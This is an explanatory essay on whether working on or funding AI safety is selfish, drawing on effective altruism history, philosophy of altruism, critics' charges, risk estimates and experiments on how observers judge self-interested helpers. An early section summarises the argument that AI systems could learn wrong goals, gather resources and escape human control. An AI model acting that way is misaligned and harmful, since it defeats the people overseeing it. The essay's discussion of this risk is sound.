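# Self-interest and altruism in AI safety careers and donations

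## What counts as a selfish reason for working on AI safety?

AI safety work is research, policy work, advocacy or funding that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many people who do or fund this work believe that AI could kill everyone, including them and their families. They also tend to describe the work as a way of helping others. Some critics, and some of the workers themselves, doubt that this description fits a choice that might save the chooser's own life, and they call the choice selfish. "Selfish" can mean several things here.

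A 30-year-old engineer with a young child leaves a software company to join a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. She thinks there is a real chance that AI will kill her before she grows old, and this frightens her. She also cares about strangers, and would want them to be safe even if she were in no danger herself. She finds the new work more absorbing than her old job, and it pays well. When friends ask why she changed jobs, she sometimes gives one of these reasons and sometimes another, and she is not sure how much each one mattered.

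### AI safety and effective altruism

People in the field disagree about what the term "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it should cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including harm from biased decisions and lost privacy. They acknowledge that many researchers use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. The engineer's motives are puzzling only if the term is used narrowly, since work on biased hiring software would do little for her chances of reaching 80.

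Harding and Kirk-Giannini also summarise the usual argument that advanced AI could be dangerous in its own right. As systems become more capable, they get better at pursuing distant goals through long sequences of actions without human supervision. Training does not reliably give them the goals their designers intended. A designer may reward something slightly different from what she wants, or a system may learn a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in other situations. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system with the wrong goal would have a reason to gather resources and come into conflict with people. If it were capable enough, people might not be able to stop it. The result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

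Nobody can measure how likely this is, but researchers have estimated it. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 1,580 people responded to the latest round, in December 2024. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The question also covers futures in which people lose control of their affairs but go on living, and it sets no date, so only part of that 10% is a risk that the engineer herself will die.

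Some people in the industry think the danger is closer. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported that this was his personal view, not the company's, and that he thought the risk from present models was low. Others reject such figures altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The strength of the engineer's self-interested reason depends a good deal on which estimate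 she accepts. If she accepts LeCun's, her own safety gives her almost no reason to change jobs, but if she accepts Hubinger's, AI is a larger threat to her over the next ten years than all the ordinary causes of death at her age.

Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. It took shape around 2010, and its early members mostly compared charities that fight poverty and disease. They asked how large a problem was, how many people were already working on it, and how much difference an extra person or dollar would make. For those who took the danger from AI seriously, it scored highly on these tests, because a catastrophe would harm everyone alive and for years very few people worked on preventing one. Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, added another reason, since extinction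 would also prevent every later generation. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of the movement, used to advise on many causes and now focuses on helping people make AI go well. Donors in the movement reasoned in much the same way.

None of those steps is about the survival of the person who takes the advice. The movement's advocates were addressing people who wanted to help others, and any protection for the helper was a side effect. The field has since grown to include people who never shared the movement's outlook. Some of its jobs now offer high pay and prestige, so a person's job reveals less than it used to about why they took it.

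### Self-interest, selfishness and altruism

A person's self-interest is what is good for them, including survival, money, status and enjoyment. Acting on it is not always selfish. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, the philosopher Joshua May gives the example of wanting a well-deserved nap, which benefits only the sleeper but harms no one.

Selfishness is giving one's own interests more weight than is permissible, at the expense of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades with one who pushes someone else onto it to save himself. In a weak sense, both do what they most want. We still see the second as far more selfish, so acting on one's own desires does not by itself make a person selfish.

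The engineer's fear for her life is self-interested, but it would make her selfish only if it led her to place a burden on someone else that she had no right to impose. Changing jobs does not obviously do that, because any protection her work brings will also reach other people. She could fairly be called selfish if she took a post for the salary, knowing that a better candidate would otherwise fill it, or if she neglected her child for the sake of the work.

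Psychologists do not always distinguish selfishness from self-interest. In *Healthy Selfishness and Pathological Altruism*, Kaufman and Jauk (2020) built a questionnaire to measure "healthy selfishness" and found that people who scored high on it also tended to report greater well-being and genuine concern for others. What they measured is closer to self-interest than to selfishness in the sense used above. The finding is a correlation, but it is evidence against the assumption that people who attend to themselves must care less about others.

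Altruism is concern for the good of others for their own sake, whether or not the person acting also gains or loses. Richard Kraut's *Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a driver who slows down near children at play because she cares about them and does not want to hurt them, but also because she does not want to be convicted of reckless driving. Kraut argues that a single motive cannot be both altruistic and self-interested, but a single act can come from both kinds of motive. The engineer had mixed motives in this sense, since she moved partly because she did not want to die and partly because she did not want strangers to die.

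A sceptic may suspect that the engineer's concern for strangers is only fear for herself. May's distinction between ultimate and instrumental desires makes this suspicion clearer. An ultimate desire is for something as an end in itself, and an instrumental desire is for something as a means to something else. If the engineer wants strangers to be safe only because their safety and hers go together, her desire is instrumental and she is not an altruist. If she would still give up something to prevent a danger that threatened another continent and could never reach her, she cares about the people there for their own sake. Psychological egoists hold that no one would pass such a test, because all human motives are ultimately self-interested. Most philosophers reject this view. Even if it were true, it would be a poor basis for criticising the engineer in particular, since it would apply equally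 to nurses, firefighters and her critics.

Altruism also does not require sacrifice. In another of Kraut's examples, a man who is too ill to use his theatre ticket rings the box office so that someone else can have it. His motive is purely altruistic, and he loses nothing. Kraut calls an act altruistic in a weaker sense if it is done at least partly for the good of others, and in a stronger sense if the agent also expects it to leave her worse off. The engineer's move is altruistic in the weaker sense but probably not in the stronger one, since she probably did not expect to be worse off with interesting work and good pay.

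The critic can still point to Kraut's example of a person who will never do anything unless it is best for himself. Each of his acts might also have a kind motive, but we would still hesitate to call him an altruistic person. The engineer's job change is therefore weak evidence about her character, because nearly all her reasons favored it at the time. Her choices when self-interest and altruism conflict would be better evidence.

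People often confuse altruism with impartiality. Moral impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, no matter whose they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) traces one version to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who held that the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". A mother who sits up all night with her sick child is altruistic but not impartial, and most people would think it monstrous if she regarded the child as merely one among millions. The philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that everyone's good is equally important from Sidgwick's point of view, but asks whether that point of view should govern all our practical reasoning, given that each of us has our own life to live. The engineer can fall well short of impartiality without being selfish,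 but she sets herself a harder standard if she claims to have chosen the job by comparing causes impartially.

### What the engineer stands to gain

Her possible benefits differ in who receives them and in whether they depend on the work succeeding.

The most dramatic selfish reason for someone to move into AI safety is her own survival. But a lower risk of global catastrophe is a public good, a benefit that everyone receives whether or not they contributed to it. If other researchers make AI safe, she lives just as long as if she had helped. Her change of job therefore improves her chances of survival only to the extent that it lowers the risk further.

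A parent who works on AI safety so that her family will survive is acting partly for her own benefit, since losing her child would be about the worst thing that could happen to her. But she also wants the child to live for the child's sake. Kraut gives the example of a parent who arranges for her children to prosper long after she dies. She will never see the result, so she can't be doing it for the pleasure of seeing it. The philosopher C. D. Broad used the term "self-referential altruism" for unselfish concern for people because they are one's own.

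Money and status best fit the ordinary picture of a selfish motive, because she receives them personally, whether or not the risk falls. Whether they gave her a reason to move depends on what she would have had otherwise. If the software company paid more, her present salary still benefits her but gave her no reason to move, so someone who looks only at her current pay will misjudge her motives.

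The engineer's enjoyment of her work also benefits only her, but her motive may not be self-interested. Kraut imagines someone who immerses herself in philosophy because she finds its problems deep and important. Doing philosophy may well be good for her, but she does not do it for that reason. The engineer may be drawn to a hard technical puzzle in the same way. This motive is not altruistic either, and it could lead her to choose the most interesting problem when a duller one would protect more people.

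The last benefit is a good conscience. May retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who had been arguing that everyone acts from self-interest when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. When his companion pointed out the inconsistency, Lincoln supposedly replied that he had done it for his own peace of mind. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler had already answered this kind of argument by saying that we usually get pleasure from a thing because we wanted it, so the pleasure is a by-product of the desire. If Lincoln had cared nothing for the piglets, he would have had no unease to relieve. Butler's argument does not cover every case, since a person might help purely to escape guilt, but the engineer's satisfaction is poor evidence that she acted to get it. Some ancient thinkers went further, according to Kraut's *Egoism and altruism* (1998), and held that a person's own good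 consists largely or entirely in acting virtuously. On that view, the engineer's good conscience is a sign that she is living well and gives no reason to doubt her motives.

### Three questions behind one word

Someone who calls the engineer selfish may doubt that her work does good, that she deserves credit for it, or that her judgement can be trusted. Answering one of these doubts does not settle the others.

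Whether her work does good depends on its effects. Her tests may catch a dangerous system before its release, find nothing that others would have missed, or help a careless company build a more powerful system sooner. Her motives affect these outcomes only if they change what she does.

Credit depends much more on why she acted. Philosophers use the term moral worth for the credit a person deserves for an act, as distinct from whether the act is right or does good. Suppose a colleague joined the group purely for the salary and then finds a flaw that would have cost many lives. He has done a lot of good but earned little moral credit. Another colleague, moved by concern for strangers, gave up a career she loved, but her research turns out to make the danger worse. As Kraut points out, we can find something admirable in a person's motive and still judge that she should not have acted as she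 did.

Suppose someone who works on AI safety tells a donor that AI is very dangerous and that her group needs money. Her salary depends on people believing the first claim, and her fear may make it seem more certain to her than the evidence allows. But someone whose own child is at risk also has a strong reason to find out what works, perhaps stronger than that of a donor who mainly wants to feel generous. Purely altruistic motives would not make her reliable either, because a person who has given up a career for a cause will not want to learn that the cause was a mistake. Since a biased person can still be right, the donor can ask what evidence she has, and put the same question to people who would lose nothing if the danger proved small.

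## Who calls these choices selfish, and on what grounds?

Many of the people who call these choices selfish are close to the field. The best-known version of the accusation came from a journalist who admired effective altruism, and other writers have since been harsher. Some versions come from forum comments, each of which is one person's opinion. Different critics accuse different people, including the researcher who hopes to survive, the programmer who concludes that the world needs programmers, and the rich donor who passes over the poor. One writer asks whether the donors who avoid AI safety are the selfish ones.

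### Self-protection

*No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) describes an organisation whose staff do not save for retirement. It was posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI, where one reader commented that preventing a planetary catastrophe from killing you is "pretty much selfish". The reader did not mean this as a rebuke, and added that making yourself happier is as good a way as any of raising the world's total happiness. For this reader, the important question was whether a person could do something about AI risk without giving up too much of their own happiness.

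A harsher critic could argue that paying for AI safety work is like paying to strengthen the dam above one's own village. A villager who does this is not giving to charity, even though her neighbours stay dry too, because she would have the same reason to pay if she disliked every one of them. People who have stopped saving for old age seem to expect an AI catastrophe within their own lifetimes, although some may instead expect AI to make everyone so rich that pensions are pointless. If they do expect a catastrophe, they have a direct stake in the work because their own survival may depend on it.

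Another commenter in the same discussion put one person's chance of making the critical contribution at 1 in 10,000 at most, because thousands of people are already involved. At those odds, a purely selfish person would have little reason to do the work if only an ordinary lifespan were at stake. But the commenter imagined living for a million years if AI goes very well, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million years is worth a hundred years on average. Someone who expected that might accept a good deal of unhappiness now. The commenter doubted that most people in the field reason this way, and suspected that some had simply thought the work sounded fun.

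AI safety work might save the worker's own life, but that is weak evidence that she does it for that reason. Even if she does, she takes no more from her neighbours than the woman with the dam does. The accusation of selfishness is stronger against someone who asks others to admire her sacrifice, since protecting oneself is not obviously a sacrifice.

### Professional convenience

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended Effective Altruism Global, a conference at Google's offices in Mountain View. Matthews recalls in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that he had thought of the movement as the people who cared about malaria nets and caged hens. Most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI. His Vox article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) described the movement as very white, very male and full of tech workers. He wrote that, at the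 risk of overgeneralising, the computer science majors had "convinced each other" that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research.

An anonymous critic on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, found it "convenient" that one of humanity's biggest problems turned out to be computers, and that a movement popular in Silicon Valley told people to solve it by taking comfortable jobs there and donating some of their pay. The critic joked that if the trendy jobs had been in potato farming, the movement might be warning everyone about tubers. The critic did not think the arguments for AI risk were obviously wrong, but wanted to know why the community's agenda matched its members' hobbies so closely.

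This is a serious worry even if nobody is lying or greedy. People notice the problems they understand, talk mostly to others with the same training, and like to hear that their skills matter. A group of sincere people can end up with a conclusion that suits them if they check a flattering argument a little less carefully at each step.

In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Carey (2015) argued that people who try to reduce AI risk "can't win", because critics dismiss them as uninformed if they are not computer scientists and accuse them of self-promotion if they are. He added that the best-known figures had come to the subject by different routes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner, had wanted to build AI before he turned to making it safe. Nick Bostrom was a philosopher, and Stuart Russell was already a professor of AI when he decided, during a sabbatical, that Yudkowsky's ideas had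 merit.

A second reply, *No, CS majors didn’t delude themselves*, also appeared on the EA Forum. Its author had been studying genetics and economics when AI first became a worry, and remembered the early worriers as mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers. Computer scientists had, if anything, been harder to persuade. Almost everyone the author knew had already found another cause, such as poverty or factory farming, where they thought their skills would be useful. Many early worriers had also become anxious and despondent, because they saw no clear solution and thought themselves unqualified to look for one.

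This is one member's account of friends and colleagues, and someone who disagreed might remember a different crowd. But Matthews's later recollections fit it fairly well. The people he met at the conference included Amanda Askell, then a philosophy doctoral student, and Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal. Neither had moved to AI safety full-time yet.

As Carey's complaint shows, a critic can't fairly count both a computing degree and the lack of one as evidence that a person is wrong. But the critic doesn't have to trust whoever has the degree. When a drug company's chemists report that its new drug is safe, patients can reasonably want the opinion of chemists who work elsewhere. In 2015, few independent experts had looked into whether AI was dangerous. The second reply compared the situation to nuclear weapons, arguing that people close to the relevant physics were bound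 to see the danger first and that their profession was no good reason to doubt them. A commenter objected that researchers in every field think their field is important, so their alarm is not strong evidence either way.

One person who replied to the anonymous critic went further, arguing that AI risk would be a terrible argument for an AI engineer who wanted to convince herself that her present job was the best way to improve the world, because it implies that speeding up AI is probably harmful. Someone answered that the proposed strategies looked more like attempts to make AI work without backfiring than attempts to reduce the risk of extinction. That answer is more persuasive now. Chris Olah, whom Matthews also met in 2015, later co-founded Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI systems, and Askell now shapes the personality of its model, Claude. They may well be right that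 safety-minded people should be at the frontier. But a person can now believe that AI is extremely dangerous and, partly for that reason, take a job at a company that builds it.

A commenter under the second reply read Matthews more charitably, suggesting that he may have been objecting to the remedy. Computer scientists might be right that AI is dangerous but too quick to conclude that the answer is more computer science, when lobbying or a change in society's general approach to AI might do more. Carey had pointed out that people in the field were already briefing politicians and working on strategy. I still think this objection is harder to answer than the original, because expertise about a danger doesn't make someone a fair judge between a remedy she is good at and one she isn't.

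### Class interest

In the same Vox article, Matthews made the broader accusation that the movement was becoming obsessed with ideas that reflected the "class position and interests" of its members more than a desire to help actual people. Several people at the conference had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with AI risk.

The worry is that fear for their own safety may bias people toward AI. A well-paid programmer in California is very unlikely to die of malaria or lose a child to it, but AI is one of the few global problems that could kill her. If fear even slightly affects what she considers urgent, she may rank AI first and sincerely believe that she has compared the world's problems impartially. If she donates on that basis, children whom her money could have saved will die.

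Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) calls the diversion of money and attention from global health "an enormous gamble". It cites an estimate by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that a $5,000 donation to the Malaria Consortium could save a life. Saving a life in the poorest countries costs about 180 times less than in the United States or Britain. The article also finds it unsurprising that technologists who are enamoured with AI rank its dangers above all others. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) likewise linked the rise of longtermism to believers in the "tech and billionaire classes". 34th Street (2026), a student magazine, reports that a plurality of effective altruism's efforts now go to preventing human extinction by rogue AI.

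Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, put the accusation more bluntly in *Defective Altruism*, a 2022 article in Current Affairs. Effective altruists, she said, "tell privileged people what they want to hear", which is that saving humanity depends on listening to the rich and not to those who have fought oppression for centuries. She pointed to harms that AI was already helping to cause, such as predictive policing and remote killing in war. She also thought the supposed threat from superintelligent machines was nonsense, and the article agreed. It mocked the idea that better computer-generated pictures of cats were a sign of much more powerful systems to come, but such systems have since arrived. Gebru's complaint about who gets to set humanity's priorities does not depend on the article's scepticism about AI's abilities.

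Other critics look at who receives the money. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt drew on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who argues that effective altruism has a public face concerned with poverty and a core concerned with AI. Donations inspired by the public face go to people in the poorest countries. Gleiberman says the recipients in the core are the effective altruists themselves, including privileged students at elite universities, and that perks the movement once told donors to give up have become essential to their productivity.

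This treats the people who receive a grant as if they were the people it is meant to help. A grant for a malaria vaccine also pays well-educated scientists, and nobody concludes that they are its real beneficiaries. But the public can eventually check whether the vaccine works, and it is much harder to check whether an AI safety grant has made anyone safer. Weiss-Blatt also accuses the movement's founders of planning from the start to mislead donors. The forum posts she collected show that several prominent members thought poverty was a better way to introduce people to the movement than AI, and that some advised keeping quiet about AI in public. The posts are weaker evidence of a plan to deceive, since the members argued about this openly and did not all agree. Even a plan to deceive would not show that the founders were selfish, because people can mislead donors for a cause from which they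 expect nothing for themselves.

The obvious reply to the class accusation is that poor people would die in an AI catastrophe too. Yudkowsky, whom Quillette quotes, predicts that "literally everyone on Earth will die". A commenter under the EA Forum's copy of *The AI people have been right a lot* applied the point to charity, arguing that malaria nets look much less valuable if AI is going to kill everyone in a few years.

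Fear of extinction isn't limited to the rich, either. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, took the danger seriously and blamed it on some of the world's richest men. One of them was Google's co-founder Larry Page, who was worth about $120 billion and had reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist". If class interest determined people's opinions on AI, the owners of technology companies would have at least as much reason to play down the risk as to exaggerate it.

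Still, a donor can accept all this without knowing where her money would do the most good. At $5,000 a life, a million dollars would save about 200 people. If an AI catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, the same million would have to reduce its probability by 1 in 40 million to save as many lives on average. Nobody can measure whether a particular grant achieves that, and a badly chosen grant could increase the risk. Timing matters too, because averting a catastrophe in ten years does nothing for a child who dies of malaria this year. People can also face the same danger without having any say in how much others spend on it, as Gebru complained.

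### The donor who wants to see results

Effective altruists have long criticised donors for preferring good that they can see. An interviewee in 34th Street said that people do less good than they could because they favour help that is tangible, visible and close to home. A writer on the EA Forum made the same criticism of people who give to poverty charities.

The writer imagined a donor called Alex, who expects to give away $1 million over a lifetime and chooses a poverty charity over an organisation that works on existential risk. Alex believes the charity can save a life for $4,000, so the money would save 250 people. Alex also estimates that giving it to the existential risk organisation would be about ten times as good, equivalent to saving 2,500 lives on average, although it would probably achieve nothing. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and future generations aren't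 counted, that average implies a chance of about 1 in 3.2 million that Alex's money prevents it.

The writer suspected "some kind of moral narcissism" in wanting to raise the odds that one's own actions make a difference at the expense of everyone's expected welfare. If all donors were like Alex, nobody would fund work that might succeed only because many people contributed. The writer was not trying to shame anyone, and admitted giving overwhelmingly to poverty charities.

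One commenter thought that whether Alex's choice is selfish depends on Alex's reasons. On this view, it is selfish if Alex believes the other gift would be morally better but finds the poverty charity more satisfying, but not if Alex thinks there are good moral reasons to prefer reliable ways of helping.

Two others argued about whether such caution could be rational. One gave the example of a poor farmer who can plant sorghum, which reliably feeds her family, or a new maize that yields twice as much on average but has a 10% chance of failing completely. She should plant the sorghum, because her family might starve if the maize failed, and a double harvest would not make up for that. This is hard to apply to Alex, because a second sack of grain is worth less to the farmer than the first, while the 250th person Alex saves has as much to lose as the first. The other commenter noted that the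 first life might still matter more *to Alex*, perhaps because saving someone feels good and saving many more does not feel much better. Preferring the safe gift for that reason would technically be selfish.

The same commenter doubted that many donors think this way. When donors say they are risk-averse, they usually mean that people are bad at abstract reasoning and should give more weight to solid evidence. Such a donor does not believe that the riskier gift is ten times as good, so her choice may be mistaken, but it is not selfish.

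Cautious donors may also want to avoid different things. Another commenter compared research on existential risk to insurance for humanity, which will probably prove unnecessary but is worth buying because the loss would be so great. A donor who most wants to avoid a terrible outcome for the world therefore has a reason to fund it. Alex instead wants to avoid having given away a million dollars for nothing. That fear is about Alex's own role, which makes the accusation of selfishness plausible.

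The fear is understandable, and some people who work on existential risk share it. One researcher in the discussion had given up a planned career in the genomics of neglected tropical diseases to work on such risks, and six years later still worried that it might be the wrong work. The researcher eased the worry by donating to global disease charities, and thought it healthy for some donors to fund long shots and others to fund measurable results.

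### Motive, bias and the size of the risk

Some of these accusations would weaken if everyone accepted that AI had a 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade, and that more money would make this much less likely. The charge of self-protection would survive, because the engineer who changed jobs would have an even larger personal stake in her work, and no estimate of the risk can refute a claim about her motive. Alex would be harder to excuse. Professional convenience, though, would look like luck, as when an epidemiologist is in demand during a pandemic. The class accusation would lose most of its force, because the poor would have as much to gain as anyone.

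Now suppose everyone agreed the risk was negligible. Alex would have made the better choice. The engineer would be wrong to think she was protecting herself, though her motive would be the same. Critics would have good reason to suspect that professional habits and class position explained why so many clever people had believed in the danger.

The charge of professional convenience is therefore a charge of bias, and it matters most when the evidence is too weak to settle the question. The class accusation also begins as a charge of bias, but much of its moral force comes from the belief that the danger is small or that money can do little about it. The accusation against Alex is about motive only if Alex accepts the estimate and still gives elsewhere.

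Matthews (2015) also questioned an argument by Bostrom, who had calculated that so many people could live in the future that even a minuscule reduction in the chance of extinction would be worth more than saving a billion lives today. Matthews objected that nobody could tell whether a $1,000 donation would cut the risk by something like 1 in 10<sup>17</sup> or by an amount dozens of orders of magnitude smaller, and that the argument depended on the difference. Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, replied that the smaller kind of number was absurd. He imagined a researcher who wins the lottery twice and is then immediately swept up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists, and estimated that even this had a probability greater than 1 in 10<sup>66</sup>. He added that the AI risk movement seldom relied on Bostrom's argument.

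Alexander was right that people can't make a probability as small as they like just because they distrust the conclusion. But ruling out one ridiculous number still leaves a wide range of reasonable ones. Carey offered a more familiar comparison, taken from another speaker at the conference. A volunteer in an American presidential campaign has perhaps a 1-in-100,000 to 1-in-10-million chance of changing the result, and nobody calls her irrational for trying. Carey thought, without measurements to support him, that the best efforts to reduce AI risk were unlikely to have much worse odds.

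In 2026 Matthews wrote that he had been "wrong to dismiss" the people who took AI seriously, and that he now trusts their forecasts much more. He cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025 proved very accurate. Their main mistake was greatly underestimating how much AI companies would earn. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion. If these forecasters had been talking up AI out of self-interest, one would expect them to have overestimated these figures.

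Matthews chose these few forecasts himself, and they concern how fast AI would grow, not whether it would kill anyone. He is also careful about what he takes back, saying his mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would be hugely important, and that he need not have adopted any particular view of its dangers. He does not return to his remark about class position. He now works for the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, one of the largest in AI safety, so a suspicious reader could make his old accusation against him.

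## Why do people give less moral credit to helpers with a stake in the cause?

People who have no opinion about AI also give less moral credit to helpers who have something to gain. Psychologists study this with several versions of a short story about someone who helps others. Each participant usually reads one version and rates the helper's character. The helpful act is the same or nearly the same in every version, so differences in the ratings should come from what the researchers changed about the helper's situation or motives.

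### Donors who have lost a friend

Lin-Healy and Small (2011), in *Cheapened altruism*, use the term "charitable credit" for observers' belief that a helper is benevolent and not motivated by self-interest. They wanted to know whether a personal connection to a cause reduces this credit even when the donor has nothing to gain. A donor whose sister has leukaemia may carry a genetic risk herself, and a donor whose friend is ill may hope for the friend's gratitude. To rule out such benefits, they wrote about donors whose friend had already died and who could therefore only help strangers.

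In the first experiment, 201 people, nearly all students, read a profile of a woman who had given to a leukaemia charity. Her age, income and gift size were the same in every profile. Participants rated how nice, altruistic, kind and generous she was from 1 to 7. Her average rating was 5.36 when she had known nobody who died of leukaemia, 4.97 when a friend had died of it and 4.89 when her best friend had. Participants also thought the donor with no connection was more likely to give money to a homeless person or donate used clothes, but not more likely to give blood.

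Part of this gap is a bonus for people who help without a personal reason. Lin-Healy and Small repeated the experiment with an extra version that didn't say whether the donor had known a victim. Compared with that version, participants gave less credit to the bereaved donor and more to the donor who had known no victim.

The second experiment measured perceived motives directly. Its 159 participants rated the gift from selfless to selfish and from society-serving to self-serving. They rated the bereaved donor's gift as more selfish, with a combined score of 3.25 against 2.46 for the other donor's. The bereaved donor again scored lower on charitable traits, at 4.91 against 5.55. A statistical analysis suggested that the suspicion of selfishness accounted for about a third of this difference. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself, because the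 researchers measured the suspicion but did not vary it.

Participants thought the bereaved donor was less selfless than the other donor, but still more selfless than selfish. Both donors' selfishness scores were below 4, the middle of the scale. Participants rated the bereaved donor higher on a combined measure of loyalty and how much they would like to be her friend (5.43 against 5.04), and thought she was more likely to give to the same charity again.

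Lin-Healy and Small suspected that observers see guilt as a grieving friend's selfish motive for giving. They first asked 77 people how selfish various reasons for giving are. Getting a tax deduction scored 6.09 out of 7, avoiding guilt 4.19, and doing something good for others 1.75. Another 213 people then read about a donor to bone cancer research. Every version said that the donor had searched through many charities online, so that nobody would think the bereaved donor had just picked the first one that came to mind. Participants thought guilt had played a larger part if the donor's best friend had died of the disease (3.88) than if the donor had known no victim (2.74).

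Donors lost as much moral credit when a casual acquaintance had died as when a best friend had. Observers seem to have reacted to whether the donor knew the victim, not how well, although Lin-Healy and Small suspected that people who knew the donor would notice the difference. This is awkward for charities, because knowing a victim is one of the things that makes people give.

### Worse than doing no good

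Observers still judged the bereaved donor favorably, but they can be much harsher when a helper profits. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) opens with the case of Daniel Pallotta, whose company raised more than $305 million for charities over nine years. The public was outraged to learn that the company was for-profit and paid him nearly $400,000 a year, and it soon collapsed. Pallotta reported that one annual fundraiser went from raising $71 million to $11 million.

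In Newman and Cain's first experiment, 162 people read about a man who volunteers for several hours a week at a woman's workplace because he wants to win her affection. She worked at a homeless shelter in one story and a coffee shop in the other, and he did a good job in both. People who read only the shelter story rated his morality at 4.75 out of 9, while those who read only the coffee shop story rated it at 5.62. A third group read both stories and rated the two men about equally moral.

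Newman and Cain think the difference depends on whom people compare the man with. At the shelter, people compare him with someone who volunteers out of kindness, and he falls short. They don't make that comparison at the coffee shop because nobody expects a person to volunteer there out of kindness. To test this, the researchers told 145 people about a business owner who wants more customers. He scored 5.70 if he attracted them by giving millions to charity and 6.34 if he spent the millions on advertising, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. When the researchers added that he could have done the other thing, he scored higher for the charity (6.53) than for the advertising (5.49). In the Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*, Newman said that the effect "can be framed away".

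People's distaste for a helper's profit can also cost a charity far more than the helper's fee. In another experiment, 93 people imagined choosing a promoter for a fundraising drive. One promoter took 5% of whatever he raised, and the other charged a flat $10,000 but usually raised less. People raising money for a charity were willing to forgo about $173,000 on average before they would hire the promoter who took a percentage, compared with about $59,000 for people raising money for a corporation.

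Doing some good for gain does not always seem less moral than doing none. Newman and Cain's last experiment used a real campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave half its profits from certain products to fight disease. Participants who read that Gap kept the other half liked the company less than people who had read nothing about the campaign, but did not think it less moral.

Later studies have replicated the volunteering result. Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, repeated the experiment with 798 Americans, who rated the man at 4.63 in the shelter and 5.33 in the coffee shop. He also cites a successful replication by Alcala and colleagues (2022).

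### Which gains cost a helper credit

The engineer who changed jobs stands to gain in several ways. In *Good deeds gone bad*, Carlson and Zaki tested whether the kind of gain matters and whether it matters that the helper sought it. Participants read about people who did things like giving blood. Some read that the helper acted to get a benefit, and others that the helper merely happened to get it. The table gives the average ratings from the second of their two studies, with 406 people, on a scale from −5 (extremely selfish) to +5 (extremely altruistic).

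| What the helper gained | As the motive | As a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| A material benefit, such as a gift card | −0.96 | 2.66 |
| A social benefit, such as impressing friends | −0.48 | 2.65 |
| Good feelings | 2.89 | 3.22 |
| Nothing except that others benefited | 3.80 | 3.25 |

Helpers' ratings fell by about half a point when a gift card was a side effect of helping and by nearly five points when it was the motive. People who did something that helped nobody, such as going to the cinema, averaged 0.32. Helpers who wanted a gift card or admiration therefore seemed more selfish than people who had not helped. Wanting to feel good lowered ratings much less, and feeling good afterwards did not lower them.

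*Replication and extension of Carlson and Zaki (2018)* (Harrell and Traeger, 2026) reproduced the main results. FORRT's *Good deeds gone bad*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this replication as successful.

These results suggest that the engineer's friends will judge her far more harshly if they think she changed jobs for the salary than if they think the salary simply came with the job. Participants read the helper's motive in the story, but the engineer's friends have to guess hers, and their first guess may be generous. When Carlson and Zaki's stories mentioned neither a motive nor a benefit, participants rated the helper about as altruistic as one whose act had benefited only others. But Lin-Healy and Small's results suggest that a visible personal connection is enough to make observers less generous.

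None of these experiments tested survival as a personal gain. Survival is a very large benefit, but someone who acts to escape fear is also trying to change how she feels, and observers judged that motive fairly leniently.

The engineer's wish to protect her child is another kind of motive. Loustau and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping*, asked 199 Americans to rate how morally good various motives for helping are, from 1 to 6. Helping because it is the right thing to do scored 5.44, and helping to show the recipient that one cares scored 5.14. Wanting to strengthen the relationship scored 4.55, well above wanting others to think one is a good person, at 3.23. In a larger study, 1,238 participants rated people who helped strangers as more moral than people who helped family. The engineer's work would help both strangers and family, a case these studies did not include.

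### Admitting the gain

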